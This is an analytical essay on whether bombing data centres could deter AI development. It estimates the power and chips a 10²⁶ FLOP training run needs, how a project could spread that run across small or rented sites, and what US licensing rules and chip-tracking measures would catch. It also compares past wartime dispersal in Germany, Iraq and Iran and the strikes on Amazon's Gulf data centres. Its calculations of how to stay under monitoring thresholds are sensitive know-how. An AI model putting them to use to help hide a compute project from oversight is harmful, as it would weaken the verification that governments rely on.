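NVIDIA rates each H100 at 700 watts, and Epoch AI says a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The site would therefore need about

29,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 41 megawatts.

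Other figures lead to similar estimates. A worked example in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes 1.5 kilowatts of computing equipment per H100, which would put the run at 44 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts. At that ratio, the run would need about 33 megawatts.

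The same calculation for larger runs shows how quickly the site would have to grow. Two of the figures are guesses by Vladimir Nesov. In a reply to backslashN, he said Anthropic's statement does not rule out that its biggest models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Run | FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| Claude Fable 5, on Nesov's guess | 3 × 10²⁶ | 88,000 | 120 MW |
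| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 | 200 MW |
| Anthropic's next large model, on Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 440,000 | 610 MW |
| Epoch AI's 23-site run | 5 × 10²⁸ | 14.6 million | 20 GW |

Newer chips need less power for the same work. With the racks Epoch AI assumed for its 23-site network, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 80 racks and 16 megawatts. Existing mid-sized clusters could also complete the run. The chips in the Mistral and CoreWeave clusters are each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so at 40% utilisation the Mistral cluster would take about 85 days and the CoreWeave cluster about 143.

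Giant campuses can therefore do many runs of this size. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in 90 to 100 days. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that is about 14 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027.

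A 40-megawatt site can hold a whole training run, so it avoids the efficiency penalty of linking distant sites. It is also well below the 100 megawatts or so at which Epoch AI's public tracker tries to list American data centres. Google could replace the site's 29,000 H100-equivalents with about 0.6% of its stock. China's 10% share of the late-2025 total was about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 50 such runs at once, although many companies share those chips and most are presumably busy. An attacker that found and destroyed the building might delay the project by only a few weeks if the owner had a recent checkpoint elsewhere and was willing to take chips from other work.

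The owner could still split the run to be safe. At 90% efficiency, ten sites would need about 32,500 H100s between them, and each site would draw around 4.5 megawatts. Data centres of that size are common and attract little attention.

### What one run leaves out

A final training run uses a small share of a leading developer's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly in 2025 between research, including training, and serving users. That left around 850,000 H100-equivalents for research. A run on 29,000 would have used about 3% of them.

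A 100-day run on 29,000 H100s takes about 70 million chip-hours. At the price Macrocosmos gives for a machine with eight B200s, about $50 an hour, the same computation would cost roughly $190 million. By comparison, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

Much of the rest goes on experiments. Researchers test many ideas that fail before they settle on a method, and they need chips for every test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which

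software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

In this model, a hidden project with 29,000 H100s would make software progress about 22% as fast as a project with 850,000 H100s and the same researchers. The gap is probably wider in practice, because AI systems now do a growing share of the labour and need chips to run.

A 40-megawatt site is therefore adequate for a state that wants to produce one model and already has a working recipe, perhaps from published research or espionage, but poorly suited to a state trying to get ahead of everyone else. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains in capability to algorithmic progress, but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about AI systems that do AI research by themselves, and a state pursuing such systems would want as many chips as it could get.

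Serving users can also use up a developer's chips. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the Chinese startup Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had outgrown its computing power. Moonshot had managed to train the model but couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use it. A secret government project would have fewer users, but it would have the same problem if it wanted millions of copies of its model to do research or run military operations.

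None of this makes strikes much easier, because an owner can easily spread experiments and data generation over many sites. In Tadepalli's model, an attacker would have to destroy about 79% of a programme's research computing to halve its software progress, if the researchers and the AI systems they rely on were unharmed. This suggests that destroying one large campus would slow a national programme much less than it would slow a single training run, though the model was not designed to predict bomb damage.

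### The economics of smaller sites

If mid-sized sites are good enough for many runs, their cost matters. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, asks whether forty 25-megawatt sites could replace a one-gigawatt campus. By the calculation above, two of those sites would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s.

Small sites can use spare capacity in the existing grid, but only where the local equipment can handle the load. Lorica cites a simulation of San Francisco in which two AI sites totalling just 11 megawatts exceeded the capacity of a transformer. A modelled 25-megawatt site near Houston had spare power at night but almost none on summer afternoons. The owner could pause a training run on those afternoons but would still be paying for the idle chips.

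Dividing a project doesn't always avoid the rules for large customers. In a study Lorica cites, half of 55 utility pricing plans set the threshold for a large customer at 25 megawatts or less. In parts of the eastern United States, a new rule counts related facilities within a mile of each other together once their total demand reaches 50 megawatts. These rules were meant to protect the grid, but they also create records. A 40-megawatt data centre may be too small to interest a satellite analyst but still be one of its local utility's largest customers.

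An owner that wanted to avoid the utility could generate its own power. According to Lorica, Anthropic is reportedly spending $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts. At that price, generators for 40 megawatts would cost $80 million. A government could afford that, but the turbines would be hard to hide because they are loud and hot, need fuel and usually require permits. Neighbours have already sued xAI over the noise from its turbines.

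A commercial developer will usually find forty negotiations more trouble than one, though opposition to very large campuses may change that. Lorica reports that the incoming governor of Texas has promised to pause approvals of new data centres. Work that needs little communication between sites will probably be distributed first. Google has shown that it can send users' requests to clusters in the United States or Europe with less than 1% routing overhead.

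### Renting across borders

Instead of building its own sites, a developer can also rent machines by the hour or the year from several cloud companies in several countries. This spreads the chips across different owners and legal systems as well as different places. Frontier AI developers already commonly rent computing power. Amazon, for instance, built its New Carlisle site for Anthropic to use.

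Renting computing power abroad has given Chinese companies a way around export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips in another country over the internet. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), said in November that cloud computing had made such access increasingly possible, including through data centres in countries outside the restrictions.

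It is hard to measure how much Chinese developers depend on rented overseas computing power, because neither they nor the providers have much reason to publish details. The best recent evidence is a Business Times report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely.

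If the time between releases depended only on computing power, a doubling of that time would mean that about half of Moonshot's useful capacity was abroad. In Tadepalli's model, the share would be closer to 79%, because researchers can partly make up for missing chips. Both figures are very rough, and a company facing new restrictions has reasons to exaggerate the harm, but the figures suggest that foreign chips are central to Moonshot's work.

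### The US licensing rule

The American government moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, explains the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

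The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

This limit is very low for a rule about frontier AI. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fortieth of the run in the 40-megawatt example. To do the whole run abroad within the limit, a Chinese developer would have to spread it over about 39 data centres, or more if spreading out the training made it less efficient. Other Chinese companies could be using only a little of the computing power at those sites.

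The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Microsoft's network between Atlanta and Wisconsin would presumably count if it were abroad and had such customers. It is less clear whether the definition covers data centres owned by two unrelated companies if their only connection is a customer who sends compressed model updates between them every half hour. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

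Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat gives the government more direct leverage over an owner's future chip shipments than over the chips it already has. An owner that plans to keep expanding will probably comply, but one that has all the chips it wants might not.

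The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies are mostly exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.

### Bombing a data centre or closing an account

If a rival trains on rented chips, bombing them is a bad option even by the standards of MAIM. The building is probably in an uninvolved country, owned by a company that may be based in yet another, and used by hospitals, banks and shops as well as the AI project. The attacker would harm all of them to destroy chips that the rival never owned. The rival would lose its rental contract, but if it had kept a checkpoint, it could rent chips elsewhere and resume training.

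The provider can stop the same run by closing the account, and its own government or the host country's can order it to. Closing an account kills nobody, takes effect in minutes and can be reversed if the suspicion proves wrong, so the threat is much easier to believe than a threat to launch missiles. If a developer has half its chips abroad and loses them halfway through a 100-day run, the run ends 50 days late, the same delay that bombing them would cause.

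However, only some governments can stop a rival's project by pressuring the companies that rent it computing power. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and foreign providers depend on American chip designs, so the United States can pressure almost any company that rents to a Chinese developer. Renting therefore makes a Chinese project easier for the United States to stop without force. China has no comparable leverage over an American developer that rents from Amazon in Indiana, so it would find the rented site about as hard to stop without force as one the developer owned.

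The method also gets weaker with use, because customers who lose access, or expect to, will move what they can to chips in their own country, where no foreign provider can disconnect them. Closing an account also doesn't take back what the customer has already learned or copied. Over a fast connection, a customer could copy the weights of even a large model in minutes.

### Knowing who uses which chips

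A government can't cut off a project it doesn't know about. Three kinds of check would help it find out, and each could catch some projects that the others miss.

Customer checks, like those banks carry out, would require cloud companies to find out who is really renting large amounts of computing power and to report unusual cases. The US licensing rule already encourages providers to identify their customers, because suppliers will ask who the final users are. The checks work well against a large customer using its own name, but less well against one that goes through resellers or front companies, or divides its work among providers that don't share information.

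A chip registry would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. It is feasible because few companies make advanced AI chips, and nearly all of these chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. But its accuracy would depend on reports of later sales. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion gap was all AI servers, at an assumed $40,000 per H100, it would amount to about 80,000 H100s, enough for two or three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A registry would also miss chips sold before it began and chips China makes for itself.

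Location verification would show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply in less than 30 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. Older chips may lack the necessary features, an owner can refuse to connect a chip, and someone with enough skill and time might extract the key. The method also can't show who is using a chip, so one in Malaysia would pass the test even if a Chinese company were renting it.

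Developers could also report how they use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regular disclosures that an independent auditor would verify. In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research on capabilities and 19% to serve customers. Anthropic has begun to publish such figures voluntarily in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Audits could reassure rivals about companies that agree to them, but not about secret projects, which would not take part.

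All four approaches become harder as the number of chips worth tracking falls. The 20 data centres in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had 5,000 H100s each, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over ten sites needs only about 3,000 at each. backslashN calls Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and better methods have since made training three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it, and more to match its successors. That would take tens of thousands of H100s, which inspectors have some chance of finding, but each further gain in efficiency would shrink the facility they have to look for.

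## Dispersal under attack in past conflicts

There is no public record of a government bombing a data centre to stop a training run, so evidence of how dispersal works under attack has to come from attacks on other targets. Germany scattered its aircraft and ball-bearing factories during the Second World War, and Iraq and Iran spread their nuclear programmes over several sites. In 2026 Iran struck a commercial cloud network that Amazon had already divided among several locations. The relevant facts in each case are what the owner dispersed, how much output it lost by doing so, what the attacker could still find and hit, and how long the damage lasted.

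### German factories, 1943 to 1945

Ball bearings looked like an ideal target. Tanks, trucks and aircraft all needed them, and about half of Germany's supply came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. After the war, the US government's Strategic Bombing Survey used factory records and interviews to check what the raids had achieved. Its summary report, available in Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), finds that a raid in August 1943 cut Schweinfurt's output in September to 35% of its earlier level. If the other plants carried on as before, Germany lost about a third of its total production:

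0.5 × (1 − 0.35) ≈ 33%.

The attackers could not follow this up quickly. By the Survey's count, they lost 36 of 200 bombers in August and 62 of 228 in a second raid in October. They did not return for four months. The German government used the time to move production to other towns, redesign equipment to need fewer bearings, and draw on stocks. Machine tools had survived much better than the buildings, so workers could dig them out and set them up elsewhere.

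Production had returned to its old level by autumn 1944, about a year after the second raid. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production. Albert Speer, who ran Germany's war economy, later wrote that sustained attacks would have brought arms production to a standstill within about four months. The two views are compatible because the attacks were not sustained. Dispersal worked partly because Germany had time between attacks to carry it out.

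The aircraft industry was already more spread out. In the 1930s the Nazi government had required new aircraft plants to consist of small, separate buildings, none covering more than 75,000 square feet (about 7,000 square metres). But the plants were still large and well known, and in late February 1944 Allied bombers attacked most of the important ones within a week. The government then put fighter production under a special staff and ordered the industry to disperse. It planned to split 27 main complexes into more than 700 small plants, some of them in forests, mines and tunnels. Concentration camp prisoners dug many of the underground factories, and thousands of them died.

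Germany still increased its aircraft output, building about 1,000 single-engine fighters in February 1944 and about 3,000 in September. According to the Survey, the air force accepted 39,807 aircraft of all types in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. The 1944 figure may be too high, because deliveries exceed known losses by about 17,000 aircraft, and nobody has accounted for the difference. Officials under pressure from Hitler also had a motive to inflate the count.

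Dispersal reduced aircraft production even if the official figures are right. The industry had a lot of spare capacity before the raids, and it switched from bombers to fighters, which need less metal and labour. Both helped offset the loss. In January 1945 Speer's ministry calculated that bombing had kept 1944 aircraft production 31% below plan. Given the official output, that is a shortfall of about 18,000 aircraft. Some of it came from bomb damage and some from dispersal, which stopped work while machinery was being moved and left experienced managers supervising many small plants instead of a few big ones. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* calls dispersal one of the most important effects of strategic bombing.

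If the plan was realistic, the 31% shortfall is a rough upper limit on the loss from dispersal itself. An AI developer that lost as much efficiency would need 145 days to finish a 100-day training run. That is much longer than the 111 days in the ten-site example, but similar to the 155 days in the earlier example of a run over poor connections.

Dispersal also made the industry more dependent on railways, because the scattered plants each made a few parts and sent them away for assembly, whereas a large complex could make most of an aircraft in one place. In September 1944 the Allies began heavy attacks on the rail network. The number of freight cars that German railways loaded in a week fell from about 900,000 in August to 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in early March 1945. The report reprinted by Air University Press calls the attack on transport the decisive blow to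 the German economy, partly because factories could no longer get coal. Meilinger (2011), in *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe*, describes the result as a cascading failure throughout the economy.

Fuel was another weak point. Germany made most of its aviation fuel in a small number of huge synthetic-oil plants, which were much harder to split up than a workshop. The Survey reports that production of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September, as fighter production peaked. Many new aircraft had no fuel. The Allies could attack what the hidden workshops and their products depended on without finding every workshop.

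### Iraq after Osirak

Iraq dispersed its nuclear programme only after losing its main facility. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never replaced the reactor.

Instead, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret at several sites. It relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and soon abandoned it as too expensive, but Iraq could build much of the equipment from parts that export controls did not cover. According to former Iraqi scientists, the programme's staff grew from about 400 before the strike to about 7,000.

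The loss of output was very large. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, later found that these machines had produced little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium in total. A simple bomb needs tens of kilograms of uranium enriched much further.

Iraq had far more success hiding its nuclear programme than enriching uranium. When the United States and its allies began bombing Iraq in January 1991, their target list included only two nuclear sites. Inspectors found more than 20 after the war. The coalition had almost complete control of the air but didn't know where most of the sites were. In June 1991, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks removing uranium separation equipment from a site they had come to search. Inspections, backed by the threat of more force, did much more than the bombing to end the programme.

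Experts still disagree about whether the 1981 strike slowed or accelerated Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapon. Those who think it slowed Iraq point out that the country had no bomb ten years later and had lost what might have been its fastest route to one. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argues that the earlier programme was small, that Iraq's leaders had not clearly committed to building a weapon, and that the attack led them to make that commitment. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would also have been at the reactor, making it hard for Iraq to divert plutonium unnoticed.

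Both arguments could be right. The strike may have closed one route while making Saddam Hussein more determined to take a slower one. Nobody can know how far Iraq would have got with the reactor intact, so the length of the delay is unknown. But the case suggests a risk for strike-based deterrence. A government that lost its main data centre might start a larger project in secret, using inefficient methods it would otherwise have rejected.

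### Iran's enrichment plants

Iran had prepared for an attack by putting the main halls at Natanz, its largest enrichment site, underground and building a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain. It designed Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and Fordow for only about 3,000. A third site, Isfahan, had plants that processed uranium before and after enrichment, and tunnels where Iran stored it.

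Israel bombed these sites during a 12-day campaign in June 2025. The United States joined with seven stealth bombers, which dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, according to Al Arabiya English's *US strikes degraded Iran’s nuclear program by one to two years* (2025). Slattery, Landay and Banco report that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

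Fordow was smaller and much better protected than Natanz, but it was still bombed. Its location had been public since 2009, which gave the United States years to plan an attack. Iran had so few plants that the attackers could reach every one they knew about in less than two weeks.

Officials gave very different estimates of how long the strikes set back Iran's nuclear program. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) report the shortest, which came from a leaked early assessment. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* lists longer ones.

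| Who made the estimate | When | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early assessment | June 2025 | A few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | "Many years" |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | One to two years, probably closer to two |
| US intelligence agencies, later assessment | After the June strikes | About six months |

The last row follows from figures in Slattery and colleagues' report. Before the strikes, American analysts thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year.

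Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American analysts usually estimate the time to a weapon that Iran could deliver to a target, while Israeli analysts estimate the time to a crude device. But a crude device is easier to build, so this difference can't explain why Israel's estimate was the longest. Both governments had just carried out the attacks and had good reason to describe them as a success, so the later intelligence estimate deserves more weight than their public statements.

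That estimate measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, not how long the strikes have set it back. In May 2026, almost a year after the strikes, the estimate was still nine months to a year. If the estimate was right, Iran had come no closer to a bomb, so the strikes' effect may have lasted longer than six months. Iran may have been unable to rebuild, or it may have decided not to try while its enemies were watching.

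The enriched uranium seems to have survived. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% when the bombing began. Slattery and colleagues report that this would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* gives a possible breakdown, also from the Institute for Science and International Security, of 265 to 287 kilograms at Isfahan, up to 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz.

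Outsiders have since become less certain where the uranium is. In November 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, the IAEA still thought it had not left the three sites. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan. By June the Institute (2026) also listed Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a possible location for some of the uranium.

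Iran declared its fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November 2026 stating that the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran told the agency that the plant had been attacked, but inspectors have been unable to check.

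The strikes destroyed much of what the attackers could see and made the rest harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and an agreement to resume inspections lasted from September to November. In its June 2026 report, the agency could describe a recent inspection at only one site, the Bushehr nuclear power station. MAIM relies on rivals being able to watch each other's projects, but a strike could end the access that had made the target visible.

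A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, apparently added little to the delay. Slattery and colleagues report that two months of fighting did not change American estimates of how long Iran needed to build a bomb. American strikes mostly hit conventional forces, and some analysts thought few major nuclear targets remained that bombs could safely destroy. Eric Brewer, who used to lead US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, said that the uranium was probably too deep for American weapons to reach. US officials considered sending troops into the tunnels at Isfahan to retrieve it.

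The Institute for Science and International Security was more positive about the results. It found that the attacks had wrecked important facilities and killed people central to the programme, as Vilches Arguello reports in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. David Albright, the institute's head, said that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed." The disagreement is partly about which step matters most. A country with enough uranium may still struggle to build a working bomb if its most experienced scientists are dead.

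### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The Iranian attacks on Amazon Web Services in March 2026 are the closest precedent for a strike on AI infrastructure. Each Amazon cloud region has several availability zones with separate buildings, power, cooling and network connections, so it can normally keep running if one fails.

The first attack exceeded that limit. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that on 1 March two of the three AWS zones in the United Arab Emirates went offline, and that the Bahrain region lost one zone to a power problem after a drone exploded nearby. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre failures, called the attack the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, had disruptions. The Nation Thailand reports that the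 third UAE zone kept running, although some of its services had indirect problems.

Early reports had described the effect on customers as local and limited. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, concludes instead that ordinary cloud backups failed because the attack damaged several sites at once. Amazon's forecasts also proved too optimistic:

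| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Two UAE zones and one Bahrain zone fail |
| Later in March | Drone activity disrupts the Bahrain region again |
| 30 April | Amazon expects restoration to take several more months |
| July | Iranian state media claim that cruise missiles have destroyed a Bahrain site |
| 15 September | Amazon says it can't restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones |

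The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports the second disruption in March. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* is the source for the July claim, which is less certain because Amazon had not published an update about the site. In September, 198 days after the first attack, Amazon said it was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening. That is almost twice the length of a 100-day training run.

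Having several sites in Bahrain did not protect Amazon's cloud region there. Amazon has three sites in the country and could not restart several of them, according to AFP's *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that damage across several zones exceeded what Amazon's regional services could withstand. Bahrain is only about 50 kilometres long, so an attacker that could hit one site could probably hit the others.

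Moving work to other regions was much more successful. Careem got back online quickly after moving to other data centres overnight, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*. Amazon told Haranas that by September most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. The reported July attack seemed to have no effect on Amazon's services because the company had already moved its customers elsewhere. Customers that kept their only copy in the affected data centres lost it permanently. A developer that stored all its checkpoints in neighbouring data centres would take the same risk.

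A training run might not recover as fast as Careem, which moved overnight. An app needs a small share of a cloud company's machines, while the 10²⁶ FLOP run described earlier would need about 29,000 H100s. Copying its checkpoint would be easy, but the owner would have to find that many free chips or take them from other work. Justin Copie, who heads one of Amazon's partner companies, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is.

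### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These cases can't be used to estimate how often dispersal succeeds, because there are only a few of them and they are well known because something dramatic happened. The list would omit a programme hidden so well that nobody attacked it, or a concentrated project that its owner gave up under threat. Choosing different cases could also make strikes look more effective. For example, Israel bombed a single Syrian reactor in 2007, and there is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it. The cases are more useful for identifying what dispersed projects still depend on.

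Iran's enriched uranium is the closest parallel in these cases to a checkpoint. Uranium at 60% has already had most of the enrichment it needs for a bomb, so it preserves the work of centrifuges that have since been destroyed. But Iran has to move it in metal cylinders, perhaps in view of a satellite, and each kilogram can be in only one place. A developer can copy a model's weights to several countries in minutes or hours and still have the original. Bombing is therefore even less effective against a nearly finished model than against a stock of uranium.

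AI chips may be harder to salvage or replace than machine tools or centrifuges. Germany rescued its machine tools from ruined buildings, and Iran makes its own centrifuges. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and can't say how many centrifuges Iran has now. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and a state under export controls might have to wait years to replace a large number of them. Chips may also be easier to ruin than machine tools, since fire and sprinkler water can damage electronics that a blast has missed. Amazon's slow recovery is consistent with this, although the war probably delayed repairs too.

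Transport links were a serious weakness for Germany because most of its scattered factories made only parts of an aircraft. A training run has the same weakness in its network links if its developer splits the model's layers among sites. Under data parallelism, each site has a complete copy of the model, so an attack on network links should do less harm to a well-designed run than the attack on railways did to Germany.

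Electricity is closer to Germany's fuel problem, since a data centre can't run without power, just as a fighter can't fly without fuel. A drone that missed was enough to cut off power to the Bahrain zone that failed on 1 March. Generators help until their fuel runs out, but an AI campus uses far more power than an ordinary data centre, so storing weeks of fuel would be difficult.

The two kinds of project also run on different timescales. Germany took about a year to restore its output of ball bearings, relying partly on its stocks in the meantime. An AI developer cannot store unused computing time, so if it loses chips, it loses the work they would have done each day until it replaces them. If it leads a rival by only about six months, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated the United States leads China, a recovery as slow as Germany's would take about twice as long as the lead it had.
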